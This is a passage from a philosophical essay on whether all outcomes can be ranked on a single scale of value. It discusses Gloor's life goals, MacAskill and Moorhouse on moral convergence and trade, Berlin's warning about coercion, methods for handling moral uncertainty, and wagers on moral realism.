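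Agreement about needless suffering wouldn't be trivial to Mackie or to the animals, so the complaint is a good defence of realism. But it does not support a single scale, because people who agree about needless suffering can still disagree about which suffering is needless. Whether a medical experiment that hurts ten mice and saves one child causes needless suffering depends on how the mice's pain is weighed against the child's life.

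### Life goals without error

Gloor doesn't think people would all converge on one aim even for their own lives. In *The Life-Goals Framework*, he defines a life goal as an objective that someone wants for its own sake and pursues strategically across her whole life, not just at work or when it is convenient. A life goal might be to live as long as possible, be a good parent or reduce animal suffering.

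He suggests that people choose life goals much as they choose how to spend a weekend. Someone deciding whether to go skiing imagines the fun on the slopes and the cold queues, and compares them with a comfortable weekend at home. If she goes, being "warm and cozy" may come to seem lazy, and being cold may seem a chance to build resilience. She already knows most of the relevant facts, but she is also deciding which of her motives to identify with.

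A life goal involves the same sort of choice on a much larger scale. Someone who wants to live for a billion years should probably treat the next few decades mainly as a means of surviving until medicine can extend her life. Gloor would rather have a short, easy life, and he thinks that both of them may fully understand the options and that neither need be making a mistake.

A defender of the single scale can accept much of this. If one person flourishes as a novelist and another in the navy, both lives can score highly on the same measure of welfare. But she can't accept that several measures are equally defensible. Gloor argues that several are, because people have to decide what "good for someone" means before they can add it up.

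She might try to avoid the problem by measuring how far people get what they want, whatever it is. Gloor has three objections. People have conflicting desires, and it is unclear which ones count as their real preferences. The proposal also doesn't settle whether to create new people with new preferences. Finally, satisfying a preference may not benefit the person who has it. An activist may want animals to suffer less even if it makes her less happy, so getting what she wants may not make her life go better.

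Gloor claims that more than one answer is defensible once certain errors are gone, though not every answer is. Sorting pebbles, for example, is not a form of altruism, and some people adopt a goal because of false beliefs or to cope with fear. He describes a woman with agoraphobia whose goal is to be happy close to home, and wonders whether it is what she truly wants.

Gloor's account of how people choose doesn't establish that claim. People might reach life goals by comparing imagined futures and still choose the wrong ones, just as they sometimes choose the wrong career. Gloor acknowledges that he relies on earlier arguments against realism and that the framework is what he thinks remains after those arguments. It is best read as a plausible picture of ethics without a single scale. It adds to the evidence against such a scale mainly by describing disagreements that more information seems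 unlikely to resolve.

### How much does present agreement prove?

Nearly everyone thinks that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many political disputes are largely about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that this is weak evidence that humans share the same underlying values and only need to work out the details.

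Their first reason is that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist wants people to be healthy because illness hurts, and someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfying preferences wants the same because sick people can't do what they want. They can support the same hospital without agreeing about final value. But with far more advanced technology, the hedonist might favour a life of unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences, and the other would think that life nearly worthless.

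People also have reasons to conform. Someone with very unusual moral views may lose friends and business partners, and a group that holds them may face coercion. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their agreement with other Americans is poor evidence that both groups independently discovered the same truth.

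MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Similarly, people whose moral views are close now may not agree after much more reflection. The comparison doesn't show that they will diverge, because walkers heading for the same town get closer together however far apart they began. Realists and their critics disagree about whether moral reflection has such a common destination.

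The apparent moral progress of the past few centuries may not show that there is a single true scale. Many societies have abolished slavery, extended rights to women and come to value democracy, but people who grew up with modern values will naturally see a trend towards those values as progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal values might instead have spread because of who won certain wars, because they suit industrial economies or because trade rewards conformity. None of these causes would guarantee further agreement in a very different world.

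They also point out that a total utilitarian could see the same history differently. If American women had kept having an average of at least four children each, the United States might now have more than a billion people, most of them glad to be alive. On that view, the move to smaller families may have been an enormous loss. Factory farming is another example, since it didn't exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

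Superintelligent advisers might correct factual mistakes and expose bad arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to help, and they think people are more likely to agree about morality if realism is true. But if realism is false, they see little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways to reach the same moral views. Some people will trust simple principles more than their reactions to particular cases, while others will do the reverse, and they can't settle which to trust by correcting their factual beliefs.

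Even people who agree on classical utilitarianism could disagree about which future is best. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to maximise pleasure minus pain. They still have to decide which experiences are most pleasant, including kinds that nobody has ever had, and which sorts of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open questions "free parameters". If pleasure has an objective intensity, there may be a correct answer for Ana and Ben to look for. Otherwise, they could use the same formula and want completely different futures.

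### Which claim does disagreement weaken most?

People disagree about all five claims of the single-scale view, but realists can explain some of these disagreements more easily than others. Self-interest and attachment to family help explain why people resist impartiality. Some opposition to judging acts by outcomes alone may come from religious rules, or from doubts about whether pushing a man off a bridge would stop a trolley. These explanations show how people could reject a true claim, though they don't prove impartiality or "outcomes only".

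Disagreement about the sum is much harder to explain in this way. Hardly anyone has a personal stake in whether value is the sum of people's welfare or the sum of its square roots. Most religions have no doctrine about whether to maximise the total or the average. Philosophers have studied the arguments, agree about the arithmetic and often use the same imaginary cases, in which the facts are not in dispute. If any moral disagreement would survive ideal conditions, this one is a good candidate. So disagreement weakens the claim that value is a sum of welfare more than it weakens the other four claims.

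Someone who rejects the sum can still think that some other formula gives the right number for ranking all outcomes. But people also disagree about how to weigh learning against relief, or extra lives against better ones. We would expect these disputes if there were no exact rates to find, and also if exact rates existed but nobody could detect them. We therefore can't use the disagreement to decide between these possibilities. It does mean that a defender of the single scale loses a natural argument, that exact rates best explain why careful people arrive at the same figures, because careful people don't agree on the figures.

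Moral realism requires much less agreement than a single scale of value does. Suppose ten moral questions are open, and ideal reasoners have an even chance of agreeing on each. If the questions are independent, the chance that the reasoners would agree on all ten is about one in 1,000, while the chance that they would agree on at least one is about 999 in 1,000. Real moral questions are not independent, since a good argument for hedonism would settle several at once, so complete agreement is more likely than this calculation suggests. But a realist who thinks only that torturing someone for fun is wrong needs one answer to be correct, while a complete scale for 100 outcomes requires 4,950 correct comparisons. People who agree about the torture may disagree about most of those comparisons.

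## What should a defender do while others disagree?

Suppose a councillor is sure that the reservoir is one point better than the clinic, but her colleagues don't believe in points and vote for the clinic. She could accept the vote, bargain with them or try to bypass it. None of the five claims in the single-scale view mentions other people's consent. If forging two ballots would secure the reservoir and have no other effects, "outcomes only" implies that forging them isn't wrong.

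### Berlin's charge

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, blamed a belief of this kind above all others for the slaughter of individuals in the name of justice, progress or the happiness of future generations. The belief was that everything people rightly value must fit together in the end, so that there is one final answer to how to live. Berlin opened the lecture by observing that people who agree about ends have only technical questions left, about means. Someone certain of the right ends may therefore see little need for politics, just as engineers see no need to vote on how much weight a bridge can bear.

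In an address printed in The New York Review of Books in 1988, Berlin described how this belief leads to coercion. A ruler who thinks he knows the only way to bring mankind lasting happiness will think any sacrifice justified. If people tell him that another policy would make them happier, he will blame their disagreement on ignorance or malice and overrule them.

In the same address, Berlin affirmed "a world of objective values", so he was not attacking realism. He meant ends that people pursue for their own sake and that outsiders can understand without sharing. But he thought these ends conflict. Complete liberty for wolves means death for lambs, and strict justice leaves no room for mercy. He concluded that the idea of a perfect society, one with every good thing in it, is incoherent.

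A defender of the single scale can agree with him about that. She believes there is a correct rate at which to give up liberty for equality, but the best available outcome may still involve a terrible loss. She also thinks some sacrifices are too great, since an outcome that loses more welfare than it gains is a worse one. But she may accept very large sacrifices. If a revolution would give a billion later people one extra unit of welfare each, she has to count it as an improvement even if it kills ten million people who each lose 90 units.

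Berlin's history doesn't show that belief in a single scale makes people coercive. He mentions armed prophets who wanted to save only their own race, so they weren't impartial. Someone who thinks that values conflict and have no correct ranking can also force his own choice on everyone else, because he sees liberty as only one good among many. So believing in the scale doesn't commit anyone to imposing it, but it does remove one reason for restraint, the thought that other people's priorities may be as sound as one's own.

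### Why a utilitarian might leave people alone

Mill gave a utilitarian argument for restraint in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should coerce adults only to prevent harm to others, and he argued that this limit would make people happier in the long run. People differ in what makes them flourish, and nobody knows in advance which ways of living will turn out well. He therefore wanted society to allow "experiments in living".

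Suppose there are ten equally promising ways to run a school, and one would add five units of welfare per child while the rest would add nothing. An official who imposes one method on every school has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right one. If ten schools each try a different method, one of them will find it and the others can copy it. The defender has reason to want such experiments even if she is certain that value is a sum, because she still needs to find out which lives contain the most welfare. Mill's argument protects people less well once the experiments have produced results. Experiments also can't show how much learning is worth a given amount of pain, so they don't settle the disagreement between Ana and Ben.

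A similar argument supports keeping promises and respecting rights. If voters knew that the councillor would forge ballots for a one-point gain, nobody would trust the count, and her opponents might start forging ballots too. She could try to keep the forgery secret, but people who think they have found a harmless and undetectable way to cheat are often wrong about the harm, the risk of being caught, or both.

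The defender may also be wrong about the plan itself. Suppose that imposing it would increase welfare by 100 units if she is right and reduce welfare by 300 if she is wrong. She should impose it only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that she is right. Berlin warned that certainty about the effects of drastic measures always leads to avoidable suffering. A person who wants to overrule everybody else has good reason to doubt her own confidence.

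These arguments give a utilitarian strong reasons to respect other people's choices in ordinary politics, but they depend on the figures. If success would add 10,000 units instead of 100, a 3 per cent chance of being right is enough to justify imposing the plan. Berlin's worry is therefore hardest to answer when the stakes are vast.

### Uncertainty between theories

The councillor can know exactly what each building would do and still doubt that value is a sum. This is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose handling it much as people handle ordinary risk, at least when the theories allow it. One gives each moral theory a probability, multiplies this by the value that the theory assigns to an option, and adds up the results:

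expected value of an option = p₁ × V₁ + p₂ × V₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first theory and V₁ is the value of the option according to that theory. (MacAskill and his co-authors speak of "choiceworthiness" instead of value, because some theories care about more than outcomes.)

Suppose the council has promised to build the clinic. The councillor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that only total welfare counts, and a 20 per cent chance that promises also matter.

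| | Clinic | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare (80%) | 17 | 18 |
| Promises matter (20%) | 10 | 7 |
| Expected value | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| Promises matter, in smaller units | 100 | 70 |
| Expected value with the smaller units | 33.6 | 28.4 |

With the first set of figures, she should choose the reservoir. Multiplying all the second theory's numbers by ten would not change how it ranks any option or gamble, but she should then choose the clinic. Any multiplier above four-thirds has the same effect. Nothing in the theory makes one set of numbers more correct than the other.

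So the proposal needs a second common scale to convert one theory's units into another's. Harsanyi's theorem raised a similar problem about comparing Ana's welfare with Ben's, but this one is worse because Ana and Ben both exist, while at most one of the two theories is true. A realist has to say how much a broken promise would have mattered if a false theory had been true, and it is hard to see what could make her answer correct.

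Sometimes the theories agree about something, which can then serve as a common unit. Carlsmith points out that if someone accepts total utilitarianism under either of two accounts of moral facts, it is natural to say that a life matters equally under both. This helps less when the theories disagree about what has value. Suppose Ana thinks it equally likely that a mouse's pain counts as much as a child's and that it counts for one hundredth as much. She has to decide whether to let ten mice suffer to spare one child the same pain.

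- If the child's pain counts as 1 on both theories, a mouse's pain has an expected value of 0.505. Ten mice count for about 5, so she should spare the mice.
- If a mouse's pain counts as 1 on both theories, the child's has an expected value of 50.5. Ten mice count for only 10, so she should spare the child.

Ana's beliefs are the same in both calculations, and she has no obvious reason to measure by the child instead of the mouse.

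A common scale also gives great weight to theories on which a lot is at stake. If Ana gives a theory a probability of 1 per cent, it will determine what she does whenever it puts more than 99 times as much at stake as her other theories do. This resembles the earlier problem of tiny probabilities of huge value, except that the small probability is now that of a moral theory being true.

### Voting and bargaining

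The simplest way to avoid comparing theories is to act on the most probable one. But this ignores how much is at stake, and the result can depend on how one counts theories. Suppose Ana thinks total utilitarianism is 40 per cent likely to be true and the view that people have rights is 60 per cent likely. She then acts on the second view. If she divides that view into six versions, at 10 per cent each, total utilitarianism becomes her most probable theory, although her confidence that people have rights hasn't changed.

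She could instead let the theories vote, with votes in proportion to their probabilities. Majority voting can go in circles. Suppose three equally probable theories rank the town's options like this:

1. Clinic, reservoir, library.
2. Reservoir, library, clinic.
3. Library, clinic, reservoir.

Two of the three theories rank the clinic above the reservoir, two rank the reservoir above the library, and two rank the library above the clinic.

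For theories that only rank options, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer a method based on the Borda count. Each theory gives an option one point for every option the theory ranks below it, and the points are weighted by the theory's share of the votes. This always produces a ranking, but in its simple form an irrelevant option can change the result. Suppose a theory with 60 per cent of the votes prefers a clinic to a reservoir, and a theory with 40 per cent prefers the reservoir. The clinic wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If we add a slightly worse reservoir, which both theories rank just below the original one, the clinic gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points and the original reservoir gets 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4, so the original reservoir wins.

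For theories that also measure gaps but share no unit, the three philosophers suggest rescaling the values so that they have the same spread in every theory. Apart from differences in probability, each theory then has equal influence. But when there are only two options, rescaling makes the gap between those options the same in every theory, so the more probable side always wins, even if it has almost nothing at stake.

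A defender can choose as if the moral theories were bargaining, with each giving way on what it ranks as less important. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for bargaining between people, which is to choose the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains, each measured against having no deal. Suppose Ana gives two theories equal probability. Plan A has a gain of 6 on the first theory and 4 on the second, and plan B has gains of 4 and 7. The products are 24 and 28, so she chooses B. Multiplying the second theory's numbers by ten makes the products 240 and 280. She still chooses B, so the method doesn't need a common unit for the two theories.

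The bargaining method does need to specify what each theory gets if there is no deal. If the first theory would get 3 units without a deal, its gains fall to 3 and 1, the products become 12 and 7, and Ana should choose A. Ana has to make up the no-deal result because she is only imagining that the theories bargain, whereas in bargaining between people it is usually a fact about the world.

Some conflicts between moral theories are easy to settle. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) gives the example of one theory on which we should fill the universe with beings that have as much welfare as possible, and another on which we should preserve humanity but the number of humans doesn't matter much. Setting aside a small region for humans and the rest for those beings almost completely satisfies both theories. But the single-scale view calls for using the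 whole universe for one purpose, so if Ana is unsure between it and a theory that calls for using the whole universe for something else, she has to choose.

### Betting on realism

Someone can also be uncertain whether there are any objective moral truths. Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, argues that anyone who is morally uncertain can't be a confident realist. He thinks the main route to realism is confidence in a particular moral theory, so a person who doubts all of them should also doubt realism. This inference seems hasty, because mathematicians were sure that Fermat's last theorem was either true or false long before anyone proved it. But moral realists, unlike those mathematicians, often don't know what would settle the question.

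Some people doubt realism but still think they should act as if it were true. They reason that if it is false, nothing matters and they lose nothing by acting on it, while if it is true, they may do a great deal of good. The argument resembles Pascal's wager that people should live as if God exists because they have everything to gain and little to lose. *Can Pascal's Wager Save Morality from Ockham's Razor?* defends a related argument about what to believe, drawing on Parfit. Parfit observed that if there are objective truths about what we ought to believe, perhaps we ought to believe in them, and if there are none, it isn't true that we ought to disbelieve in them either.

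Carlsmith tests the wager about how to act by imagining a deal offered by an angel called Martha, who knows whether there are moral facts over and above the natural world. If you accept and there are such facts, she will give you 100 dollars. If there aren't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred children alive. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that such facts exist and a 99 per cent chance that nothing matters. By the wager's reasoning, you should accept, because the deal is worth one dollar on average and the burning would happen only if nothing matters. Carlsmith thinks hardly anyone would accept, or should.

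The wagerer can weaken her view by allowing a small chance that things matter even in a purely natural world. Say she assigns a 10 per cent probability to there being non-natural moral facts, 1 per cent to things mattering without them and 89 per cent to nothing mattering. Martha offers her two buttons. The red one saves one life if there are non-natural moral facts, and the blue one saves nine lives if there aren't. She expects the red button to save 0.1 of a life that matters and the blue one only 0.09, so she prefers a 10 per cent chance of saving one person to a 90 per cent chance of saving nine.

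Carlsmith thinks the wagerer is wrong to treat a world without moral facts as one in which we should be indifferent, because if there are no moral facts, there is also no fact that we ought to be indifferent. People can still care whether children burn, and most would. The wagerer may reply that such caring has no justification if realism is false. But to conclude that it shouldn't affect her decision, she has to assume that only objective reasons count, which the other side denies.

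Gloor makes much the same objection, that the wager begs the question. It works only for people who already think their actions matter incomparably more if there are irreducible moral facts, and he doubts that many people would think so on reflection. He also discusses a wager on naturalist realism, which has less effect because people who care about happiness, for example, will go on caring about it even if realism is false. It mostly gives people who haven't made up their minds a reason to keep reflecting.

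Another problem is working out what the supposed moral facts require. In *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik compares the wager to praying to an "Omnibenevolent Square Circle" that might do unlimited good. If an idea makes no sense, nobody can say what would follow from its being true. A wagerer can answer that many able philosophers find realism intelligible, which can't be said of square circles.

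Gloor illustrates the problem with a dialogue about "metaethical fanaticism", his term for making objective morality one's life goal however unlikely it comes to seem. Bob has built a safe superintelligent machine and asks it to do whatever is objectively good. The machine replies that the phrase doesn't refer to anything, and gives a 0.2 per cent chance that it is wrong about this in a way that would matter to a well-informed Bob. Bob tells it to act on that chance. It warns him that it might spend most of the universe's resources on something like maximising complexity or entropy, because it would be trying to interpret an idea it finds meaningless. Bob then insists that morality must have something to do with the wellbeing of sentient creatures, but now he is relying on his own convictions about what matters, which he had wanted to avoid.

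The dialogue doesn't count against realism, because Gloor stipulates that the machine is almost certain realism is meaningless, but it does raise a difficulty for the wager. A sensible wagerer would say that if anything is objectively bad, pain is, and she would never let the machine maximise entropy. But if she is that sure about pain, she could oppose pain without the wager. Even a successful wager would support only realism, so she would need further arguments before she acted as if value were a sum.

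### Moral trade

People can also make deals that are possible because their moral views differ, as Ord discusses in *Moral Trade* (2015). For example, suppose Ana cares most about animals and Ben cares most about poverty. Ben offers to stop eating meat if Ana gives £500 a year to a charity that feeds the poor. Each of them values the deal in their own units.

| | Ben stops eating meat | Ana gives £500 | Whole deal |
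|---|---|---|---|
| Value by Ana's view | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| Value by Ben's view | −3 | +10 | +7 |

Ana and Ben both think the deal makes the world better, and nobody has to convert Ana's units into Ben's. Ben would still accept if all his figures were multiplied by a thousand. This is a great advantage over adding up expected value across theories. The deal also doesn't require Ana and Ben to agree on whether realism is true.

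The deal requires trust. Ana has to believe that Ben will really give up meat when she isn't looking, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Some people can't make such deals in good conscience. If Ben thought it wrong to bargain over what he owes to the poor, he would have to refuse. A defender of the single scale doesn't have this problem, because she will give up some of one good for more of another whenever that raises the total. For the same reason, Ben may wonder whether she will keep her side of the deal once he has kept his.

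### Dividing the future

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse are pessimistic about everyone coming to agree on what is good, but more hopeful about trade. They imagine a future in which most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind, and a small minority are total utilitarians. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach, each group has a future close to the best possible by its own standards. The minority might achieve this by trade even if it starts with few resources, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies. Groups can also gain from trade if they differ over how soon they want things or how much risk they will accept.

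Sometimes one use of resources satisfies two views. Suppose one group values only bliss and another only wisdom. If they divide a galaxy equally, each gets half of what it could have had. If they create a society of people who are both blissful and wise, each might get 90 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse call views like these "resource-compatible".

But they doubt that two sides will gain much from compromise when each wants as much as possible of one very particular thing. A being built for the most intense bliss, for example, may have no room for wisdom. People with similar views can even be worse trading partners than people with very different ones. Two people who both care about worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The same goes for two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is the most pleasant. The defender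 of the single scale can therefore compromise easily with people whose wants are limited, but not with those whose wants are as unlimited as her own.

Threats could undo much of the benefit. If Ana cares about animals and Ben doesn't, he can threaten to mistreat many of them unless she hands over some of her resources. She loses whether or not she gives in. If suffering is much easier to produce than happiness, or counts for more, even rare threats could be disastrous. Suppose the same resources can do 50 times as much harm as good. If people used 2 per cent of the world's resources to carry out threats, the harm would outweigh all the good done with the other 98 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so might lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

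Other dangers come from how people make decisions. A majority could ban something that it merely has no use for but that a minority values highly. The timing of a bargain also matters, because people who would accept a modest share of resources now might want far more once they are rich enough to satisfy their more limited wants. If only a few people hold power, it is also less likely that any of them has the correct view.

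MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of readers of earlier drafts disagreed about that last danger. They thought that even a global dictator, under good conditions, would discover what is truly valuable and pursue it. But a dictator could learn the truth and not care. Or he could avoid learning it if believing it would make him care, as people avoid lectures about how much they ought to give to charity. This is a good reply to a realist who trusts one well-advised ruler to find the scale and act on it.

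She might still conclude that she should seek power for herself, since the best future is a narrow target and other people may aim at something else. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer with a calculation. They first assume that people's values will never converge, that someone has a billionth of the world's power, and that the future will therefore have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. If she spends her life increasing her power a hundredfold, the future will have about a millionth of that value. They then assume instead that people's values would largely converge under good conditions, and that if humanity survives, the future will be 10 per cent as good as it could be. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 is then also worth a millionth of the best possible future. They think someone who devotes her life to the problem could do better than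 that, so she should act mainly on the assumption that values will converge.

They allow an exception for anyone who could multiply her power enormously. On the same proportions, someone who could gain a thousandth of the world's power would secure 1 per cent of the best possible future, which is ten thousand times as much. So the calculation gives ordinary people a good reason not to seek power, but it does little to restrain the people Berlin was worried about, the few who could seize a lot of it.
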